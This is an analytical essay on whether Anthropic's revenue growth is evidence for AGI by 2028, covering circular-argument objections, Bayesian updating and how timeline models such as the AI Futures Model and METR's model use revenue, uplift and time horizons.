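The same test looks harder once coding is separated from everything else. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue doesn't seem to be public, but it is probably large, because the surge of early 2026 followed an improvement in coding agents. Sales are also concentrated among a few customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of revenue. Microsoft sells its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, which offers Claude among other models.

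Suppose coding brings in half of the $81 billion run rate and could grow to $1.2 trillion a year, as much as all the world's software engineers might earn. For total revenue to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, the other half would have to grow from about $40 billion to $8.8 trillion, or roughly 12-fold a year. If coding brings in 80% of revenue today, the rest would have to grow about 18-fold a year. In either case, revenue from outside coding would have to grow faster for more than two years than Anthropic's total reported revenue has in any full calendar year.

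The reason coding came first also affects how much AI could earn without AGI. Current models may be better at programming than at other work, in which case sales elsewhere will have to wait for better models, as the defender's reply implies. Or programmers may have been easy customers because they adopt new tools quickly, can test the results automatically, and can usually undo a mistake, none of which is true of a hospital. If that is the main reason, sales to other professions could grow for years with only modest improvements in the models.

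Both explanations are probably true to some extent. If revenue outside coding kept rising while models improved little, that would favour the second explanation and make revenue in the trillions without AGI more likely. Anthropic releases new models too often for anyone to have observed this yet.

### Four ways it could turn out

The table divides low from high revenue at $1 trillion a year for the leading AI company. AGI has its usual meaning, except where the table refers to Larsen's narrower test.

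| | Low revenue | High revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Anthropic meets Larsen's test in 2027 with a model it uses mainly for its own research. Customers buy weaker versions, chips are scarce, and revenue is a few hundred billion dollars. | A company sells AI that can replace most office workers. Revenue passes $1 trillion within a year or two, as fast as customers can adopt it and chipmakers can supply it. |
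| No AGI | The coding market fills up, open models push prices down, and other professions adopt AI slowly. Anthropic earns about the $200 billion it projects for 2028, then grows like an ordinary large company. | AI becomes a standard tool in software, law, medicine and engineering over about ten years. People still direct the research and do the physical work, and revenue grows by 30% or more a year. |

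## Is the argument circular?

It seems likely that no company could earn $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028 without AGI, since there isn't time to sell anything weaker so widely. But if so, Larsen's critics could argue that anyone who forecasts that revenue has already forecast AGI, so the forecast can't be a separate reason to expect AGI.

The circularity objection applies only to the top of Larsen's range. Few people think $100 billion of revenue requires AGI, and Anthropic's revenue has already grown to $81 billion.

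### The puppy analogy

A commenter on Larsen's post made the objection with a parody. In the parody, a puppy has doubled in size over the past few weeks, and if it keeps doubling, it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant super-puppy could get that big, so the puppy must be a mutant. The more sensible conclusion is that the puppy will stop growing.

Another commenter made the same point, saying they already believed that the trend would break if AGI didn't come. "If the trend holds, AGI comes" is logically equivalent to that belief, so they learned nothing new from it.

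One reply was that the argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise, and that the puppy's owner seemed to reject the first, that growth will continue. According to this reply, the analogy fails because everyone knows roughly how big dogs get, whereas nobody has seen a mature AI industry, and AI could in principle do all the work that people do.

The critic agreed that the puppy was a bad analogy but still had a narrower complaint. Larsen assumes that Anthropic can't earn $10 trillion without AGI. The critic argued that any evidence the revenue is coming must therefore also be evidence that AGI is coming, and that Larsen should just present that evidence.

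A third commenter blamed the word "AGI". Without it, Larsen is saying that Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a couple of years if revenue keeps growing at its current rate. The critic said this was exactly the edit they wanted. The new wording is clearer, but it no longer gives a date for AGI, and it leaves open whether the growth will last.

### What survives of the objection?

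In the simplest kind of circular argument, the conclusion is also one of the premises, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* explains. Larsen's argument is not circular in this way, because neither premise gives a date for AGI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) discusses a subtler problem, using an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Someone sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jessica's identical twin, Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's appearance doesn't support its conclusion, because Jocelyn looks the same. A passport in Jessica's name would support it.

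The critic is in effect saying that three years of tenfold growth are weak evidence for AGI, because they would look much the same whether Anthropic was heading for AGI or for the top of an S-curve. Signed contracts worth $10 trillion for 2028 would be stronger evidence.

A little arithmetic shows where the problem lies. If $10 trillion by the end of 2028 requires AGI by then,

chance of $10 trillion = chance of AGI × chance of $10 trillion given AGI.

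Suppose a forecaster puts the two factors at 20% and 10%, which gives the revenue a 2% chance. After another good year for Anthropic, the forecaster doubles that to 4%. The forecaster might now think AGI is twice as likely. But the reason might instead be that Anthropic has more customers and chips and so could earn more from AGI if it came, which would make the revenue more likely without making AGI more likely.

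Past growth can still be evidence about AGI without any forecast of $10 trillion. This case is closer to another of Wright's examples, in which someone sees a player kick a ball between the posts, concludes that the player has scored, and infers that a football match is going on. The kick is evidence of a match even if the referee disallows the goal. Similarly, rapid growth can be evidence that AI is becoming more capable even if Anthropic never earns anything close to $10 trillion.

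So the objection holds for the forecast but not for the revenue Anthropic has already earned. It is also a reason to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who raised their probability of short AGI timelines when coding agents improved should raise it less, or not at all, when those agents bring in money.

Larsen's argument may persuade a reader who trusts revenue trends and has no firm view about AI progress, but it can't persuade the commenter who expects the trend to break without AGI, because neither premise gives that person a reason to change their mind.

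### Does a trend need an explanation?

Like Larsen, Schubert (2026) prefers revenue to other measures, and in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calls it arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. Very long timelines would require growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect this.

Yarrow Bouchard replied that nobody should extend a trend without knowing what causes it. For example, a car that is accelerating now will not eventually exceed the speed of light. Bouchard wrote that continued growth in AI revenue depends on what happens to the technology, which puts the debate "back to square one".

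Bouchard is right that a revenue chart can't show how good AI will become, but goes too far in calling it mysticism to extrapolate a trend without explaining it. At the end of 2025, extending Anthropic's tenfold growth would have predicted its 2026 revenue far better than the company's November projection did, even though Anthropic knew much more about the causes of its growth. This single success is a reason to give the trend some weight, though it doesn't show that the method is reliable.

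The burden of proof matters less than either side suggests, because whichever side bears it, a forecaster still has to assign probabilities to both continued growth and a slowdown.

### How much should a year of growth change a forecast?

Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* that whether a circular argument is bad depends on its content rather than its form, and they use probabilities to tell good ones from bad. The same approach can show how much a forecaster should learn from Anthropic's revenue.

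Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. This is the prior, the estimate before the new evidence. The forecaster also thinks that a year of tenfold revenue growth has a 40% chance of happening if AGI is that near and a 15% chance if it isn't. These two numbers are called likelihoods. If the growth happens, Bayes' rule gives

chance of AGI = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%.

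It may help to picture 100 possible futures. AGI comes by the end of 2028 in 20 of them. The year of tenfold growth happens in 8 of those 20 and in 12 of the other 80. Once the growth has happened, only the 20 futures that include it remain possible, and 8 of them have AGI by the end of 2028.

If growth falls short of tenfold, the other 80 futures remain, and 12 of them have AGI. The estimate drops from 20% to 15%.

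Before the year begins, the forecaster expects a one-in-five chance of ending at 40% and a four-in-five chance of ending at 15%. The average is 20%, the same as the prior. This holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so an observation can't be evidence for a claim if every possible result would have counted in the claim's favor. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with witch trials, in which accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and said the devil had stopped her from leaving if she stayed.

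Someone who takes rapid growth as a sign of AGI, but blames any slowdown on a shortage of chips, is making a similar mistake. The shortage may be real, but it would make tenfold growth less likely even if AGI is near, so both growth and a slowdown would be weaker evidence. If the likelihood of such growth when AGI is near falls from 40% to 20%, growth raises the estimate only to 25%, and a slowdown lowers it only to 19%.

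The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as tenfold growth. In 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue will almost certainly pass that mark, while its run rate could just miss it. Anyone who chooses between the two measures in December can use the year as evidence for either side.

### Why a second year of growth adds less

Applying the same likelihoods to a second year of tenfold growth would raise the estimate from 40% to 64%. That increase is too large, because "no AGI by the end of 2028" covers very different futures. Bouchard points out that the growth so far is compatible with an investment bubble, and with useful but narrow AI that won't lead to AGI soon.

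The table splits the forecaster's 80% into two cases and keeps the average likelihood across them at 15%. All the numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a tenfold year | After one such year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| No AGI by then, but AI becomes a huge industry | 30% | 35% | 52.5% | 53% |
| No AGI by then, and AI revenue soon levels off | 50% | 3% | 7.5% | 1% |

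The first year of growth nearly rules out the hypothesis in the bottom row. The probability of AGI rises a lot, but the probability of the middle row rises by even more percentage points, making it the most likely of the three. The second year changes the probabilities very little, because the bottom row is already nearly ruled out and tenfold growth is about equally likely under the other two hypotheses.

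Josh You drew much the same distinction in the discussion of Schubert's essay. He thought Anthropic's growth in early 2026 had ruled out the possibility that language models were merely the next smartphone or internet, barring a catastrophe or a global moratorium. He wrote that the growth strongly suggested, but did not prove, that AI would soon transform the economy.

### Where could the likelihoods come from?

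The results depend almost entirely on the two likelihoods, and nobody has measured either. The next table keeps the prior at 20% and the chance of tenfold growth if AGI is near at 40%. It changes only the chance of tenfold growth if AGI is not near.

| Chance of tenfold growth if AGI is not near | Estimate after tenfold growth | Estimate after slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 18% |
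| 15% | 40% | 15% |
| 5% | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 91% | 13% |

A commenter on Larsen's post made this point by comparing his argument to the claim that aliens must exist because there are 700 quintillion planets. More planets make aliens more likely, but nobody can say how likely without knowing how often life arises.

The 1% in the bottom row is much too low, although company history seems to support it, since no earlier company is known to have grown tenfold in a year from a base like Anthropic's. Anthropic's surge in 2026 followed better coding agents, which are well short of AGI. Improvements of that kind can evidently produce such a year, and they could happen even if AGI is decades away.

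The other likelihood can't be estimated from history, because AGI has never arrived. The closest substitute is how much revenue people with different timelines expected. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, asking when they expected human-level AI and how much OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning a year later.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with what happened. The median forecast for the three companies' combined run rate was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the true value, but only 58% of the 111 valid ranges contained it.

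Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

Half of these people expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics. If growth surprised even them, it was not something that people with short timelines confidently predicted and everyone else missed. The growth may still be evidence for short timelines, but only if the people who held them were less surprised than the rest.

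Epoch AI compared the two groups' accuracy on five benchmarks and found no significant difference, but published no such comparison for revenue. Someone could use the revenue ranges in the survey's data to work out how much probability each group had given to $30 billion. The groups' expectations are not quite the same as the true likelihoods, but using them would be better than inventing likelihoods.

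### Which revenue levels would be most informative?

A year of tenfold growth is more informative when the company is already large, because many kinds of useful software could take a company from $1 billion to $10 billion, but very few products could take one from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in a year. The likelihoods below are again invented, and each row starts from a prior of 20%.

| Growth in one year | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
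|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 40% | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |

The likelihoods fall in both columns because a company needs chips and customers as well as good models. As a result, the growth in the last row, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in 2028, would be very informative about AGI if a leading company achieved it. Forecasters would learn very little if it didn't happen, since such growth is unlikely in any case.

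A commenter on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast suggested a lower bar of AI companies still more than doubling their revenue each year at around $100 billion. Anthropic could reach that size in 2027. Growth that fast would be some evidence that each new model opens new markets, which is unusual for a company that has already found a successful product. But Nvidia has already doubled its revenue at that size by selling chips, so the test can't distinguish AGI from a very large AI industry.

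Growth above $1 trillion would distinguish them much better, but it would come too late to give much warning. Even at tenfold growth, Anthropic would not pass $1 trillion until a year before the end of Larsen's range. And if customers take a year or two to adopt AGI once it exists, as Amodei expects, the most informative revenue figures will appear after AGI has arrived.

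## How do timeline models use revenue?

The AI Futures Project has tracked AI revenue since 2025, but only began using it to help set the dates in its forecasting model in August 2026. Revenue is now one of three measurements the group uses to estimate how capable AI must become before it can take over coding. Unlike Larsen, the group relates revenue to model capability rather than to calendar time.

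### What role did revenue play before August 2026?

In *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, the leading company's revenue roughly triples each year. The group based the scenario's dates mainly on AI's progress on coding tasks, so the revenue figures were more useful for checking the scenario afterwards. When the group graded its predictions in early 2026, revenue was about 80% of the predicted level, which it later overtook. But uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' own work, was only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Even so, sales can be almost on schedule while the automation of AI research is far behind.

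In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project gave some weight to extrapolating industry revenue to $100 trillion. But the group found that revenue trends change constantly, and wanted to forecast what drives them. It chose time horizons, METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons and guesses which one would mark an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

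The model then adjusts the trend for compute and staff, which may grow more slowly and delay progress, and for AI that helps with research, which would speed it up. The trend may also bend upwards by itself, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.

Revenue was a secondary consideration in the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, published in April. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons concerned time horizons, which were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward about six months.

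The update also cited Anthropic's continued tenfold growth, and annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code nine months after its release. It didn't specify how many months this evidence moved the forecast. In the discussion below the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, someone who appears to be one of the forecasters replied that a solid trend in uplift would be much better than the time-horizon trend, and that revenue "works maybe".

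### How does the August 2026 method work?

The August model measures capability in effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. A better training method therefore counts as extra compute. The model can also express capability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI bases on benchmarks. The best score was 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year.

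The model's forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive depends on what score one would have. The AI Futures Project estimates that score in three ways, which it calls anchors.

| Anchor | Measured or estimated today | How it gives the score for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks that AI completes | Forecasters guess the horizon an Automated Coder would have |
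| Revenue | Run rate of the leading AI developer | Forecasters guess the revenue that developer would have |
| Uplift | Speed-up of coding, and how fast it is growing | The model works out when AI could do every coding task |

The rest of the model turns the score into a date, using forecasts of compute, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. Each forecaster then takes a weighted mixture of the three results. Revenue therefore affects only the forecast of when AI automates coding. The later steps go from automated coding to automated research, and then to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work. They depend on other parts of the model, chiefly its estimate of research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments.

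Linking revenue to capability partly answers Bouchard's objection to extending a trend without knowing its cause. In the model, capability and revenue both grow more slowly if data centre construction slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

But revenue also depends on the share of compute that serves customers and on the profit margin on that compute. The group concedes that its method ignores changes in both, which can be large. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving costs rose sixfold in a year, and some of that rise could have come from higher margins on much the same models.

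### How does revenue become a date?

The group found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which gives

revenue = revenue today × 10^(ECI points gained / 15).

At 15 points a year, this is tenfold annual growth. The forecasters' slower rate of 5x to 7x a year is about sixfold growth for every 15 points.

The other input is the revenue at which an Automated Coder arrives. Suppose it arrives when the leading company's revenue reaches $1.2 trillion a year, roughly what all the world's software engineers might earn. This threshold is an illustration, not the group's own figure. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate hits US$65 billion, source says* puts the starting point at $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026, so revenue has to grow by a factor of 18.5. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 ECI points, this takes 15 × log(18.5) / log(6), or about 24 points, so the Automated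 Coder would have an ECI score of about 185. At 15 points a year, AI reaches that score in March 2028.

The next table varies both inputs. The $240 billion threshold assumes that AI does all the engineers' work for a fifth of their pay. The $2.4 trillion threshold assumes that AI costs as much as the engineers and that coding brings in half the company's revenue.

| Revenue growth per 15 ECI points | $240 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
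|---|---|---|---|
| 10x (past trend) | February 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| 6x (middle of the forecasters' range) | April 2027 | March 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2.4x (Anthropic's pace from August to October 2026) | January 2028 | November 2029 | September 2030 |

The date is again most sensitive to the growth rate. Using the bottom row's growth rate instead of the middle row's delays the $1.2 trillion date by 20 months, while doubling the threshold in the middle row delays the date by less than five months.

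In the first three months, Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than even the forecasters' slower rate of 5x to 7x a year. Growth in that range would have taken its run rate from $65 billion to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. Three months is a short period for testing a forecast, though, and growth in the first half of the year had been far above that range.

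The fit also depends on whose revenue is used. The group uses the leading developer's, but the tenfold growth rate is Anthropic's, and OpenAI earned more until the spring of 2026. If the series switches companies when the lead changes, it runs from OpenAI's $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to Anthropic's $65 billion in July 2026, or growth of about 4.8x a year. This is just below the forecasters' range. Their cautious growth rate is therefore close to the leader's actual growth, and the tenfold rate looks too high for this purpose even without any slowdown.

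### How does uplift become a date?

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also gives a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method uses uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, and assumes this part doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log(19) / log(2), or 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

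The threshold matters little here. Uplift is 32x in the full model's median case, and using that figure would add less than four months. Present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low estimate from a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | High estimate from the same study | May 2029 |
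| 1.7x | Private estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it. The staff survey's figures are probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

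Another way to estimate uplift is to count code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true figure is lower.

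The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled every two months. The group lengthened this estimate to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027 instead of May 2028.

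The surveys are weak evidence for either number. The first is a median among 30 of Claude Code's heaviest users. The second is a geometric mean, a kind of average that a few very high answers can raise, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in method.

### Do the three anchors support each other?

All three anchors gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and made him somewhat more confident in his forecast. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's post, who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo's uplift anchor had a weight of just under 50% and a median date of October 2027 for an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

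The agreement between the three calculations is less impressive than it sounds, because they share the same compute forecasts and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They differ only in how they estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs, and the same person guesses the inputs for all three. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in late 2027 might easily choose a revenue threshold that produces that date. The forecasters admit that this kind of bias is possible and say they tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

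Kokotajlo's fourth method was to compare reality with *AI 2027*. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. If reality moves at 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder takes 1.75 / 0.75, or 2.3 years, to arrive, which gives the middle of 2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. This led Kokotajlo to bring his forecast forward by a month.

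Estimates varied much more between forecasters than between anchors. The table gives the dates by which each forecaster thought an Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
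| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are later partly because he distrusts the model, and Halstead also thought it too confident. A better revenue estimate would not resolve their doubts. An earlier version gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland stuck to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

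### Which anchor is best?

Revenue is harder to game than benchmark scores or employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark, and employees can exaggerate, but neither makes customers pay. Revenue also reflects the many uses of AI that coding tests don't measure, and Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter.

The group prefers time horizons to revenue mainly because time horizons measure coding ability more directly. Commenters on the August post described ways revenue can mislead. One pointed out that capability could rise without limit while competition held revenue down. Another trusted revenue least of the three anchors because much of it came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so it could keep growing even if capability did not improve.

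The competition objection is strong because prices fell a lot in 2026. The objection about trial projects is weaker for Anthropic, whose existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies rarely expand a failed trial that much, though wider use of the same models could explain some of the rise.

A commenter raised a different problem with uplift, asking why a speed-up of any size should imply that a company can do without programmers. If one engineer with AI does the work of 20, the output without the engineer could still be zero. A reply argued that AI will take over more and more of the work until it can do all of it, so uplift shows how much remains. The first commenter then suggested that the 32x threshold could be too high or too low. Managers might start asking AI to build software directly well before uplift reaches that level, or the best programmers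 might pass it before any manager is ready to do so.

Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but forecasters disagree about whether the trend will speed up or slow down. The model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

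The same error in a threshold shifts the forecast date by a similar amount for all three anchors. If the threshold is too low by a factor of three, the date is about seven months too early for revenue that grows sixfold a year, six months for a time horizon that doubles every four months, and eight months for uplift that doubles every five. But the likely size of the error differs between anchors. Forecasters can narrow the uplift threshold to somewhere around 20x or 32x, whereas reasonable guesses about the revenue threshold differ by a factor of ten, and possibly no finite time horizon is long enough.

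Uplift has the clearest threshold, but nobody knows its present value within a factor of two. Present revenue is public, but forecasters have to guess its threshold. The best choice of metric depends on which of these unknowns is harder to estimate. Giving uplift the most weight seems reasonable for forecasting automated coding, and revenue is a useful check because its errors come from different sources.

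### What do compute-based models predict?

Cotra's biological anchors report belongs to an older family of models based on the computing power of the human brain. In 1988, the AI researcher Hans Moravec used the brain's processing speed to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also account for AI's effect on research. They divide the work into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from automating 20% of them to all of them.

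Davidson's model originally gave 2040. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because both compute and algorithms improved faster than expected. GATE gives 2034. The AI Futures Project thinks this family of models has a surprisingly good record, though that is too favorable to Moravec, whose two predicted dates are 30 years apart.

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, does not use revenue, time horizons or comparisons with the human brain. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and deliberately made it conservative.

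The model works in three steps:

1. Effective compute grows as developers add chips and improve their software. In early 2026, compute was growing 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute was growing 13x.
2. As effective compute grows, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.
3. Automated tasks take almost no time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − share automated). If AI does 95% of the work, people do the remaining 5%, and research goes 20 times as fast. The faster research then feeds back into the first step, though improvements also become harder to find.

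Kwa's S-curve has the same mathematical form as Kokotajlo's uplift method. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially in Kwa's model, as uplift minus one does in Kokotajlo's. With Kwa's growth rates and the middle of the range for the second step, the speed-up minus one doubles about every nine months. Kwa's range for this doubling time runs from about five months to nearly 14, so Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is near the fast end.

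The models also have different finishing lines. Kwa's 99% automation means a speed-up of 100x, while Kokotajlo's Automated Coder needs only 20x. Starting from a speed-up of 1.6x in January 2026 and doubling every nine months, the simplified calculation reaches 20x in late 2029 and 100x in the autumn of 2031. So nearly two years of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the choice of milestone, and much of the rest comes from the doubling time. (Kwa's model also covers all of AI research, not just coding.)

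The models also differ on whether AI ever does all the work. Kwa's S-curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100%. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would mean that people always do some important coding task better than AI. METR's note calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The choice makes a large difference near full automation, because when the 105% curve reaches 100%, an otherwise identical curve that levels off at 100% has reached only 95%.

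Kwa found that the date depends mostly on how quickly better AI models lead to automation and how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Even so, he thinks any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The 2032 date in METR's model for AI automating 99% of AI research is hard to reconcile with revenue growing tenfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would rise from $81 billion in October 2026 to more than current world GDP around the end of 2029, more than two years before the model's date. A company could hardly earn that much with AI that still needed people for a substantial part of its own development. Growth of 2.4x a year fits the model better, since Anthropic's revenue would then reach $10 trillion in the spring of 2032.

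### What has changed since August 2026?

On November 10, 2026, the group sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slow things down substantially. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI working alone that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

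The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then used several methods to forecast the new milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
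|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods uses revenue, which in the months before the update had suggested that AI progress was slowing. Anthropic's run rate rose 25% between the end of July and the end of October. The August formula equates tenfold revenue growth with 15 ECI points, so this rise corresponds to a gain of only 1.4 points, compared with the 3.75 points expected from three months of progress at the August rate. Anthropic's sales would therefore have implied that progress had slowed by more than half, while METR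 was finding that its pace had roughly doubled.

METR's estimate could be too high, and revenue may catch up once Anthropic has more chips or sells better models. But a revenue anchor that can be this far off for a quarter is of little use for detecting a sudden acceleration in research. It should be more useful over a year or more, as the effects of price cuts and chip shortages even out.

The November forecast relies heavily on a single, very uncertain estimate from METR. When Lifland and colleagues also required their simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

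The new milestone is almost the same as Larsen's definition of AGI, since both are met when AI researchers without humans would outperform human researchers without AI. The forecasters have therefore reached a date inside Larsen's range without relying on revenue. By the end of 2027, when they expect the milestone, Anthropic's run rate would be about $225 billion if it kept growing at its August-to-October pace, or about $1.2 trillion at tenfold growth.
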